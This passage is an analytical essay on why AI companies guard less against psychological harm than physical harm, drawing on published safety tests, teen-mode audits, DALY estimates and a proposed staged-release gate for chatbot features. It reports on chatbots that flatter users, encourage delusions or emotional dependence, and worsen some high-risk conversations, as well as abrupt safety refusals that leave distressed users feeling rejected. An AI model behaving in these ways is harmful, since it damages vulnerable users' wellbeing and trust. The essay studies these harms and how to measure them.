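The table leaves out several improvements. GPT-5.2 Instant did better than GPT-5.1 Instant on all three tests. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice after its release, and by late June its compliance on self-harm had risen from 84% to 97% on the version of the test used in August. OpenAI evidently works to improve these scores, but it has tended to fix problems after release, when millions of people are already using the model.

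OpenAI has kept part of its promise. It now tests for these problems before every major release and publishes results, including embarrassing ones. But it still publishes no passing score for its "safety bar", and there is no published case of a poor score stopping a launch. For Astra, by contrast, OpenAI introduced tests of whether the model behaved as intended, and a failure could block even its own staff from using the model.

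Outsiders also can't tell exactly what a score means. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the tests beyond the names of the categories. Even a perfect score would not rule out harm like product A's, because the tests grade replies and don't follow users over time.

### Tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has published somewhat similar results. In December 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, released four months earlier. It has also tested whether its models flatter users or encourage delusions. Its scores can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's, which look better, because the two companies' tests differ too much. Anthropic gave no score below which it would withhold a model.

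Google's closest published test measures manipulation. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company tested how far the model could change people's beliefs and concluded that it had not reached the manipulation threshold in Google's safety framework. The test is useful because it measures an effect on people rather than counting bad replies, but Google does not appear to have published a comparable test of emotional dependence with a pass mark.

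### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. OpenAI (2026) said that some of them needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's style. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies can still build products on GPT-4o.

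OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it, though lawsuits by then blamed the model for deaths and delusions. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users, which seems low for a product with over 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also left the model available to other developers, which it would hardly have done if it considered the model dangerous.

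Many of the remaining users were upset, and some had become attached to the model. Their protest may be evidence of the dependence that critics worry about, or an ordinary complaint from customers losing a product they preferred. OpenAI published nothing showing how many people belonged in each group or how they fared afterwards. It had an unusually good opportunity to study the effect of losing a companion, because it knew exactly who was using GPT-4o and when they would lose it.

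### Decisions about teenagers

Character.AI made the most restrictive decision. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited these conversations to two hours a day. The company cited questions from regulators about how such conversations might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly.

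That reason describes diffuse harm almost exactly, and Character.AI acted without proof that the conversations made teenagers ill. Its decision is the best counterexample to the claim that companies take precautions only against physical danger. But the decision came a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, and weeks after the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots. The company also said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, and it left the same product open to adults.

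OpenAI chose to change the product for teenagers instead of excluding them. It announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, the same day it disclosed the training pause. The mode is a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI applies to accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said the chatbot would not use romantic language with them, encourage dependence or imply that it had feelings. Parents who linked their accounts could receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

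Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the group on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have, and it talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as one. Accounts registered as adult never switched to the teen mode, even after testers said they were 13. The institute requires a score of 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three.

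Testers also received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which they had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute inferred that the system responds to an account's history more than to how serious a message is.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, because the controls on older accounts would have had more time to activate. The institute's results can't distinguish between the two explanations, but either would give parents reason to worry. Delayed activation is a less obvious explanation for the missed crisis referrals, since the institute says it confirmed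 that its accounts were in teen mode before retesting them.

The comparison over time has a different weakness. The institute ran its first round in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model on 6 August. If some replies got worse, the cause may have been the new model rather than the teen mode. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, although that would be a reason to expect a milder verdict here.

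OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's rules on weapons in late October. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. ChatGPT will also give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks. To guard against bodily harm, OpenAI is restricting answers to many innocent questions. But it also bans all romantic roleplay with minors, so for teenagers it limits both physical and psychological risks without waiting for evidence about the individual.

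### Selection, competition and what users want

Companies publicise their precautions against weapons, while journalists and lawyers uncover failures involving vulnerable users. If OpenAI had quietly abandoned a model because testers found it too flattering, hardly anyone outside the company would know. The known decisions therefore probably exaggerate how differently companies treat the two kinds of harm, and there are too few of them to estimate the difference.

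The decisions fit better with a division between risks that a safety framework tracks and risks that arise in everyday conversation than with one between body and mind. Doubt about a tracked risk triggers safeguards, while the company weighs doubt about a conversational risk against other evidence case by case. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after its score on self-harm had fallen significantly, even though suicide is a physical harm. The most expensive delay came from the risk of hacking, which injures almost nobody directly.

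Commercial pressure could produce much the same pattern. Few customers want help with pathogens, so a company loses little business by refusing it, whereas warmth is a large part of a chatbot's appeal. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that ChatGPT's head of product declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over unprecedented competition. GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Weeks later, it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational and which scored worse on emotional reliance. The timing suggests that commercial pressure played a part, but scores in unrelated categories also fell between some releases, so the decline may have been unintended.

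Reluctance to inconvenience customers can't fully explain the weaker precautions against psychological harm. OpenAI accepted that Astra's safeguards against hacking would sometimes interrupt paying customers' legitimate work, and it expected more of these interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run.

User demand is a separate and more respectable explanation. Subscribers asked for GPT-4o back, and a company needs a good reason to override what adults say they want. User feedback also helped end the April 2025 update within days, so demand doesn't always favour flattery. But those users were objecting to a chatbot that praised everything they wrote, and they would have found it much harder to notice one that left them slightly lonelier each month.

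## Whether weaker precaution for mental harm is justified

Companies and regulators may have good reasons to guard less against a feature that makes users depressed than against a fault that kills them. The simplest would be that depression does less damage. Product A's 10,000 six-month depressive episodes do as much damage as product B's 50 deaths only if depression makes the time it lasts about 40% less valuable. That percentage can be checked against surveys in which people rate the severity of illnesses.

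### Life-years lost to depression and to death

Health researchers put illness and death on one scale by counting disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. For new cases of an illness, the calculation is:

DALYs = (deaths × years lost per death) + (cases × length of illness in years × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Salomon (2015) estimated weights for 235 conditions from surveys of about 61,000 people. In most questions, respondents chose the healthier of two people described to them. The more they agreed about a pair, the further apart the two conditions' weights were. In other questions, respondents compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease, and their answers were used to place the weights on the scale from 0 to 1.

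A moderate depressive episode has a disability weight of 0.396, but most depression is milder. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* (Ferrari, Charlson and colleagues, 2013) estimated that 59% of people with major depression had mild symptoms, 17% moderate and 11% severe, while the rest had no measurable disability at the time of the survey. The average weight was 0.23.

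| Severity of product A's 10,000 episodes | Disability weight (95% interval) | Healthy years lost | Equivalent deaths, at 40 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mild | 0.145 (0.099–0.209) | 725 | 18 |
| All moderate | 0.396 (0.267–0.531) | 1,980 | 50 |
| All severe | 0.658 (0.477–0.807) | 3,290 | 82 |
| Typical mix | 0.23 (0.18–0.30) | 1,150 | 29 |

Product B causes a loss of 2,000 years, so with a typical mix of cases product A does a little over half as much damage. That would justify somewhat less care, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Ferrari and colleagues put the average episode at 37.7 weeks, which would raise product A's loss to nearly 1,700 years. A Korean study, *Estimation of Years Lived with Disability Using a Prevalence-Based Approach*, uses a weight of 0.551 for even a mild episode, and at that weight 10,000 mild episodes would cause a greater loss than product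 B. *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a survey of Dutch secondary pupils, found weights of 0.26 without suicidal thoughts and 0.30 with them, which would put product A's loss at 1,300 to 1,500 years.

The biggest omission is suicide. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting suicides under injuries, so its total for depression includes no deaths. Ferrari and colleagues estimated that people with major depression are about 20 times as likely as others to die by suicide (interval 9.5 to 42). If the ordinary suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 people a year, product A's episodes would lead to nine or ten extra suicides, which would add about 380 years of lost life. This assumes that depression caused by an AI companion carries the same suicide risk as other depression, which nobody has tested. *Does a DALY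 approach underrate the badness of mental illness?* makes a similar correction and concludes that preventing depression is worth 20–45% more than the standard weights imply.

The standard weights also omit much of what critics of chatbots worry about. They cover dependence on alcohol, cannabis and cocaine, but not on a companion chatbot, and they assign no value to poorer judgement or to sadness short of illness. They also leave out the enjoyment people get from a product, so they miss benefits as well as harms.

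The surveys undermine the idea that mental harm is usually trivial. Acute schizophrenia has the highest weight of all 235 conditions, at 0.778. Respondents rated severe depression about as badly as an untreated spinal cord injury below the neck.

### Weak evidence and harm counted as zero

A better argument for unequal treatment is that nobody knows whether product A's harm is real. Engineers can find product B's fault, but the evidence that companions cause depression is mostly correlations and short trials. An institution that acted on every suspicion would waste a lot of effort.

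An uncertain harm is usually weighed by multiplying its size by the chance that it exists. If the feature has a one in four chance of causing 10,000 episodes of depression, and otherwise has no effect, the expected loss is 288 years, about the same as from a fault certain to kill seven people. Leaving depression out of the definition of harm gives a very different result, especially visible as the product grows.

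| How the institution counts the harm | Product A, 10 million users | Same effect, 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| As certain | 1,150 years | 103,500 years |
| With a 25% chance that it is real | 288 years | 25,900 years |
| With a 5% chance that it is real | 58 years | 5,200 years |
| Excluded by definition | 0 | 0 |

Mental harms can be heavily discounted and still give a reason to act. The discount also changes as evidence arrives, whereas a harm excluded from the assessment counts for nothing whatever researchers find.

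The same calculation can show that a weak suspicion of harm justifies a study even when it doesn't justify changing the product. If there is only a 10% chance that product A's harm is real, the expected loss falls from $200 million to $20 million, which is less than the $50 million redesign would cost. But a study that settled the question early would be worth up to $15 million, because there is a 10% chance it would lead to a redesign that saves a net $150 million.

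Fair discounting must also count possible benefits. If there is a 25% chance that the companion causes 10,000 episodes and a 15% chance that it prevents the same number, the expected harm falls to 115 years. An institution that counted only possible harms would be biased against anything new.

A specialist team can sensibly exclude a harm if someone else deals with it, but a definition made for one purpose can start to affect judgements about how important the harm is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. Its severity scale had ten categories of harm, including property damage and loss of privacy, but none for mental health. If an expert counted depression as a physical injury, cases without deaths would have rated no higher than "minor", the second of five levels, however many there were,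 while Product B's 50 deaths would have rated "substantial".

Overreliance on AI, which Saeri and colleagues defined to include emotional dependence, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when experts named their top concerns. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may not fully capture what worried people. Another possible explanation is that experts rated severity only within their own fields, while everyone chose top concerns. The category also includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, so its ranking doesn't measure psychological harm alone.

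Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm, rather than how likely it is. Fearnley and colleagues note that almost nobody disputes that physical harm is bad. Diagnosed depression is nearly as uncontroversial. People disagree more about whether attachment to an AI companion is harmful, so a regulator has more reason to hesitate before restricting it.

### Correcting the product and restoring the person

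A company can reasonably release a product on weaker evidence of safety when it can correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but no one can recall a pathogen after its release.

But correcting a product does not restore the people it harmed. If product A's maker switched the feature off, many of the product's depressed users would remain depressed for months. Some would have lost jobs or relationships they would not get back. Ferrari and colleagues cite the standard diagnostic description of major depression as an episodic disorder "with a chronic outcome", since people who recover from one episode often have another. It is unknown whether depression that began with a chatbot would follow this pattern.

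The speed of correction also matters less than the speed of discovery:

harm before correction = harm per year × years until someone notices and acts

Imagine that product A causes 10,000 episodes every year. If the company noticed the harm after a month, the product would have caused about 830 episodes, or 96 lost years. After three years, it would have caused 30,000 episodes, or 3,450 lost years, considerably more years than product B would. Users would be of little help in finding the harm, because they can't tell which cases of depression the companion caused. The strength of the argument from reversibility therefore depends on how well the company can detect the harm.

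Permanence also doesn't separate mental from physical harm very well. A broken wrist usually heals faster than depression does. Death is permanent, but the comparison already counts each death from product B as 40 years, so a general penalty for permanence would count the same loss twice. Permanent harm does deserve some extra caution, because it removes the chance to learn from a mistake and put it right.

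### Choice, speech and benefit

The strongest argument for treating the two products differently seems to be that a free society lets adults take physical risks for pleasure. Using a companion app is at least as private as skiing, and a regulator who decides that someone is too fond of a chatbot is judging how that person should live. Product A is more like alcohol than a faulty battery, because its users like the same warmth that harms some of them. Removing the fault in product B takes away nothing its users want.

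Respect for choice still requires that people know roughly what they are choosing. Drinkers know that alcohol can harm them, but Product A's users can't weigh an added risk of depression that its maker has never measured. Wanting something is also imperfect evidence of benefiting from it. Kirk and colleagues found that some users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The appeal to choice is a good argument against a ban for adults and a reasonable one against compulsory limits, but it doesn't excuse a company from finding out what the risk is.

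Unlike battery standards, restrictions on chatbots also restrict speech. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California relied on psychological studies, but the Court said they showed correlation at best and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". An American law telling chatbots to be less agreeable could meet the same objection. Courts would then require the government to prove harm before acting, which is the opposite of precaution.

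That obstacle applies to governments, not to a company that changes its own product. It also varies with the measure. A rule about which opinions an AI companion may express would burden speech heavily, a limit on notifications much less, and a duty to study users' health hardly at all. The argument also applies to physical harm. Instructions for growing a pathogen are speech too, and AI companies filter them out because they could cause such harm.

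Many people enjoy AI companions, and some feel better for using them. The DALY calculation leaves out most of this benefit. If each of product A's 10 million users valued the feature at $20 a year, their enjoyment would be worth $200 million, as much as the depression costs. A company could then argue that the feature does no harm overall.

That argument is weak because it compares product A only with having no product. The definition of harm that Knox and colleagues use also allows a comparison with a better-designed companion. If a redesign prevented all the episodes and kept three-quarters of the enjoyment, users would give up $50 million in pleasure to avoid $200 million in illness. The people who enjoy the product may also not be the ones it makes ill, so the total can be positive even when a minority suffers a serious loss. The same is true of cars, and regulators still count the deaths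 despite the benefits.

### Putting catastrophes first

Safety staff and money are limited, and some AI risks are enormous. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks have about a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards, and about a 12% chance with practical ones. In the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad. The percentages are averages of personal judgements, and forecasting tournaments have produced much lower ones, though for much larger disasters.

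Even so, working on catastrophes can be expected to do more good. A million deaths, at 40 years each, would mean the loss of 40 million years of healthy life. Reducing the chance of such an event by one in 35,000 would therefore save as many years, on average, as preventing all of product A's depression. A virologist who has to choose between the two should clearly work on catastrophes.

But one person rarely has to choose between working on disasters and working on ordinary harms. A specialist in pathogens has no particular skill at measuring loneliness, and the money to study a companion feature could come from the budget for building it. No one can measure a one-in-35,000 reduction in the chance of a disaster, so the argument could justify moving almost any amount of effort from ordinary harms to hypothetical disasters. The argument also applies to product B, since preventing its 50 deaths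 is worth the same as a one-in-20,000 reduction, so a company that used it to neglect depression would have to neglect ordinary fatal faults too.

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), a study of psychological risks from chatbots, warns that developers often put off addressing impacts that look mild, although these can build up. In its survey, some people described unchallenged negative thoughts that grew into thoughts of self-harm. More than half of the responses described harm severe enough to interfere with daily activity. The survey shows that such escalation can happen, but it can't establish how often it does.

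Public attention, at least, does not seem to be a fixed quantity. In 2025 the University of Zurich reported experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which warnings about AI catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms. These results are weak evidence about how a company divides its safety staff, whose time is limited.

### The harm that caution can do

Safety measures can hurt people. The long and mistaken warning on varenicline, for example, may have steered smokers away from an effective drug. The closest equivalent for chatbots is a sudden refusal. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) describe a user who felt deeply understood by a chatbot while talking about trauma, until an automated safety warning cut the conversation off and left the user distressed and helpless. Ni and Yang call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argue that it can cause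 shame and discourage people from seeking help again.

They compare it with a therapist who ends treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids. A therapist may restrict a patient in a crisis, but stays in contact and explains why. The chatbot's stock message offers neither continued contact nor an explanation. They propose telling users about the limits before a crisis, acknowledging their feelings when a safeguard is triggered, explaining the rule in plain language and offering at least two safe ways to continue, such as a calming exercise or help with contacting a friend.

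The paper is conceptual and rests on user reports, so it doesn't show how common the harm is or whether the gentler method works. A chatbot that refuses very warmly might also deepen the attachment that made the refusal painful. But the harm could affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a filter that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would interrupt about seven people without such signs for every one with them.

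Ni and Yang observe that researchers usually measure whether a model refuses and seldom study how it refuses. Companies introduced these refusals mainly to prevent physical harm, including suicide. This is another decision whose mental effects go unmeasured. Taking psychological harm more seriously in this case would mean softening a safeguard.

### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this point in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If precaution means avoiding anything that might cause serious harm, it rules out every option, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. Banning nuclear power, for instance, may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and they fear losing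 what they have more than they value possible gains.

His objection is serious for AI companions, because keeping one off the market might protect some users from depression but leave others lonely, and no one yet knows which group is larger. A regulator who has just read about a suicide linked to a chatbot will find it much easier to imagine the users who would be protected than those who would be left lonely.

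Some defenders reply that few governments have adopted the version Sunstein attacks. In its 2000 communication, for example, the European Commission asks officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Sunstein accepts such weaker versions but thinks hardly anyone would dispute them. Yet they rule out the common argument that a company may ignore a harm until someone has proved it.

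The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more useful test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the reasoning for it must not also count against it. Withholding product A on a mere suspicion that it causes depression fails this test if there is equally good reason to suspect that lonely people would become depressed without it. Studying the feature on a limited number of users passes, because a well-run study is unlikely to cause harm on the scale it is meant to prevent. Steel also asks for the least burdensome precaution that would work, which again favours measurement over a ban while the evidence is poor.

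In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a stricter form of precaution that applies only when people can't estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Helping novices with biological weapons meets these conditions fairly well. Product A doesn't, because its users care about its benefits, and 10,000 depressive episodes are serious but not catastrophic. Sunstein also supports special precautions against catastrophe, so he and Gardiner largely agree on the cases that matter most here. Their reasoning supports treating pandemics more strictly than depression, but not treating product B more strictly than a mental harm of the same size.

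### Dread, vividness and unequal concern

Some unequal treatment may stem more from how people perceive risk than from reasons. Since the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists have asked people to rate hazards on scales such as how fatal or familiar they are. The ratings tend to cluster into two dimensions, dread and the unknown. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread consistently went together. Whether people could control a risk or had chosen it sometimes formed a third dimension, so the pattern isn't entirely stable.

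A pandemic should score very high on dread, while the depression caused by Product A should score low because it affects one person at a time, rarely kills and comes from something people chose to use. Enjoyment may reduce concern further. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that across many technologies, people tend to see the ones they find useful as safer.

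Product A also lacks identifiable victims. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested why people will spend more to save a known person than an unknown one. The best-supported explanation was that people respond to the share of the at-risk group that would die. A named child in danger is a group of one, so the whole group would die without help, whereas product A's extra cases are 0.1% of its users.

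*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study that tested part of this for AI risks. In the study, led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of these risks, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim and half gave statistics. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

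This fits the way lawsuits over named teenagers have shaped the debate about chatbots. But the study measured readers' concern right after reading, not what a regulator or safety team would do, and it did not compare mental and bodily harms of equal size. Its result would predict the same neglect of a physical harm such as a contaminant that slightly raised cancer rates. Other evidence suggests that dread isn't decisive. In the Zurich experiments, more than 10,000 people worried more about present problems such as bias and disinformation than about future catastrophe, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

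Researchers could test directly for a bias against mental harm by describing two AI products with the same expected loss of healthy years, one causing depression and the other bodily injury, and asking safety staff or regulators how much they would spend to prevent each harm. They would also have to vary whether the victims were identifiable, to distinguish a bias against mental harm from a bias against unidentified victims.

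## How a release gate for diffuse harm could work

Taking as much care over product A as over a faulty battery would require a company to find out how the companion feature affects people's mood before most users have it. A release gate could do this in six steps. The company defines which outcomes count as harm, tests the model's behavior, gives the feature to a random group of its users, compares them with users of the old version, follows a stopping rule set in advance, and keeps checking for harm after release. No AI company appears to have published such a gate for mental health, but software companies routinely use most of these steps to catch crashes and lost sales.

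The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists related gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks, including the definition of harms and acceptable risks, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

### Outcomes and behaviour tests

The company has to name the outcomes before it sees any results, because otherwise it can pick whichever measure looks best. For product A, the main outcome would be a depressive episode, which researchers would identify by giving both groups the same questionnaire and interviewing a sample of them. Counting all episodes in both groups also accounts for any depression the feature prevents. OpenAI already maps types of potential harm and asks outside mental health experts to review its definitions, but it uses those definitions mainly to judge conversations,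 while a gate needs to measure outcomes in users' lives.

Which harms a release gate can find depends partly on how its rules define harm. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, is probably the closest American law to a gate for psychological harm. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that the law passed the state's two chambers 39–0 and 64–4. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. The text published by CalMatters (2026) covers only severe, reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child", so it might not cover a feature that made a few lonely children slightly more likely to become depressed. The company must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, but the law doesn't specify any assessment result that would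 block a release.

Behaviour tests come next because they can reject a bad model before it reaches users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* simulates users with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities and scores the chatbot's replies on 13 kinds of risk. The risk was highest when supportive behaviour reinforced the user's problem. Reassurance, for example, comforts most people but can make compulsive checking worse, so a test with one typical user would miss the danger. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that models tended to do worse with elderly users, and that some aggravated the situation in over 70% of certain high-risk scenarios.

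A bad result should stop the release, but a good one should only allow the company to move on to a trial, since nobody has shown that models with better scores make fewer people depressed.

### Staged release and stopping rules

Apple lets developers release app updates in phases over seven days, according to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023). Uber has added a comparison group to its phased releases. In an example from *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019), 1% of users get a new feature on the first day and another 1% serve as controls. Both groups then grow to 5%, 20% and 50%, and everyone gets the feature on the fifth day. Software continuously compares crashes, logins and orders in the two groups, and Uber can switch the feature off if one of these measures gets worse.

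Product A would need a month or more at each stage, because depression takes longer to appear than a crash. A first stage with 10,000 people in each group could reveal large or sudden effects in a month, and a second with 500,000 in each could run for a year. The company would have to choose the users at random, because volunteers have no matching group to compare them with. The "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have this problem, since interested users could opt in.

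The company also has to decide in advance how often to check the results. If it checks ten times and stops at the first difference that reaches the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of stopping a harmless feature. Uber uses a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence to account for repeated checks. A company that checks continuously and expands at the first good result is also more likely to expand a risky feature. *SQR* (2018) addresses this error with a method for widening releases only when the measured risk is tolerable. For slow harms, the rule should therefore let the company stop early because of harm, but not declare the feature safe early.

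### Who measures, who sees the data and who can stop

The company controls users' accounts, so it has to assign them to groups. But it has an interest in a good result, so outsiders should measure the outcomes. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the project behind the month-long ChatGPT trial, is a partial precedent, although OpenAI staff took part in the research. A stricter arrangement would give each participant a code. Outside researchers would hold the questionnaires and the company would hold the conversations. Only group totals would be combined, so the company would not learn which users were depressed and the researchers would not read anyone's chats.

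Outsiders also need a legal right to the results. Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies let researchers use internal data but could withdraw access at any time because they had no legal duty to provide it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to publish their safety experiments regardless of the outcome.

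Adam's Law provides much less. Independent auditors check whether a company complies with the law, and the company cannot tie their pay to the findings. California's attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the audit report for cause, but the public sees only a high-level summary. An earlier draft would have given qualified researchers anonymised audit data, according to a June 2026 California Legislature analysis, but the final law does not.

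Drug trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping the trial. A release gate could give such a committee the power to halt the release, and could withhold the results from product managers until the trial ends. A regulator would still need the power to enforce the decision. OpenAI has promised to block launches over personality problems, but OpenAI itself makes that decision. Under Adam's Law, the attorney general would have to ask a court for an order.

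### Product A with 500,000 users per group

Suppose the company gives the feature to 500,000 random users and withholds it from another 500,000. By the end of the trial, the researchers would expect about 10,000 depressive episodes without the feature and 10,500 with it. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups, is:

√(500,000 × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.021 × 0.979)) ≈ 142 episodes

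The gap of 500 is about 3.5 times the standard error. A harmless feature would produce a gap that large only about once in 5,000 trials, so this is strong evidence of harm.

The trial would make about 500 people depressed. Releasing the feature to all 10 million users would make 10,000 depressed, so stopping after the trial would spare 9,500 people. But if the feature prevented depression at the same rate, 9,500 people would become depressed because of the delay. *Balancing Risk and Reward* also warns that slow releases delay useful features. A trial this large makes most sense for features that there is some reason to suspect of harm, such as those that encourage long personal conversations.

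### Reversing the burden of proof

If a company may release a feature unless a trial finds harm, it benefits from running a weak trial. A regulator could instead require the company to show that any rise in depression is below a fixed margin, say 0.05 percentage points, or half of product A's effect.

Spotify already uses this kind of rule for its own business. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe "guardrail" measures that a new feature must not worsen by more than a set margin. For example, a feature meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening by more than the margin. The data have to rule out a decline that large, so failing to find a decline isn't enough. No AI company appears to have published a rule this strict for depression.

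With 500,000 people in each group, a margin of 0.05 percentage points is 250 episodes. For a harmless feature, the standard error of the gap between groups is 140 episodes, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 1.645 × 140, or about 230 episodes, above the observed gap. The feature passes only if the observed gap is below about 20 episodes. Chance alone will often produce a larger gap, so a harmless feature passes only about 56% of the time.

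| Extra episodes in the feature group | Decision | Chance if the feature is harmless | Chance for product A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Release | 56% | Under 0.1% |
| About 20 to 230 | Continue the trial | 39% | 3% |
| More than about 230 | Stop | 5% | 97% |

A result in the middle row shows neither harm nor safety, so the company should be able to enlarge the trial. To give a harmless feature a 90% chance of passing the first time, it needs this many people in each group:

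n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.020 × 0.980 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 1.34 million

Testing more outcomes raises the required sample size further. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when a feature has to pass every guardrail, each test needs a higher chance of passing a harmless feature. With four unrelated outcomes and a 90% chance on each, a harmless feature would pass all four only 66% of the time. Raising the overall chance back to 90% would take about 2 million people per group for an outcome as common as depression.

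Statistics can't determine the right margin. A rise of just under 0.05 percentage points would still mean almost 5,000 extra episodes among 10 million users, and there is a good case for letting a regulator, rather than the company, decide whether that is acceptable.

### Small companies and rare outcomes

Product A's maker could find 2.7 million people for a trial, but a company with 100,000 users could put at most 50,000 in each group. The smaller company's harmless features would pass the same gate only 14% of the time. Applying the gate to every company would therefore protect large ones from competition.

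One solution is to limit the total harm instead. If the limit is 5,000 extra episodes, product A's margin stays at 0.05 points, while the small company's would be five points. That would allow far too much risk to each user, so the regulator would also need to cap the margin, perhaps at 0.5 points. Ruling out a rise of 0.5 points takes about 13,400 people per group, because a margin ten times as wide needs a hundredth of the people. Above one million users, the margin would shrink as the number of users grew.

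Adam's Law instead exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032, but not from its risk assessments. Revenue is a poor guide to how many people a product can harm. Product A's maker would have to earn $50 a year per user to reach the threshold.

Even large companies would struggle to detect small changes in rare outcomes. If 10 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year, a group of 500,000 would have about 50 deaths, and two such groups would typically differ by about ten deaths through chance alone. It would take about 170,000 people per group to rule out a doubling and 17 million to rule out a 10% rise. Among 900 million users, a 10% rise would mean 9,000 more deaths a year. For suicide, a release gate therefore has to rely more on behaviour tests, reviews of individual cases and more common warning signs such as suicidal thoughts.

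### Surveillance after release

A company can keep measuring after release if it leaves some users on the old version. Suppose product A passes and its maker withholds the feature from a random 5%, or 500,000 people, for another year. Comparing them with the other 9.5 million would give a more precise result than the original trial. A harmless feature would have a 79% chance of meeting the 0.05-point margin, up from 56%, and slower effects would have time to appear.

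Behaviour detectors can run alongside this comparison. Akpinar and colleagues used a cheap first filter that cut the replies an AI judge had to examine by 97% on a broad sample of conversations, so a company could afford to run their detectors continuously. Morrin and colleagues want surveillance to record how harms relate to model updates, which would help researchers identify the change responsible.

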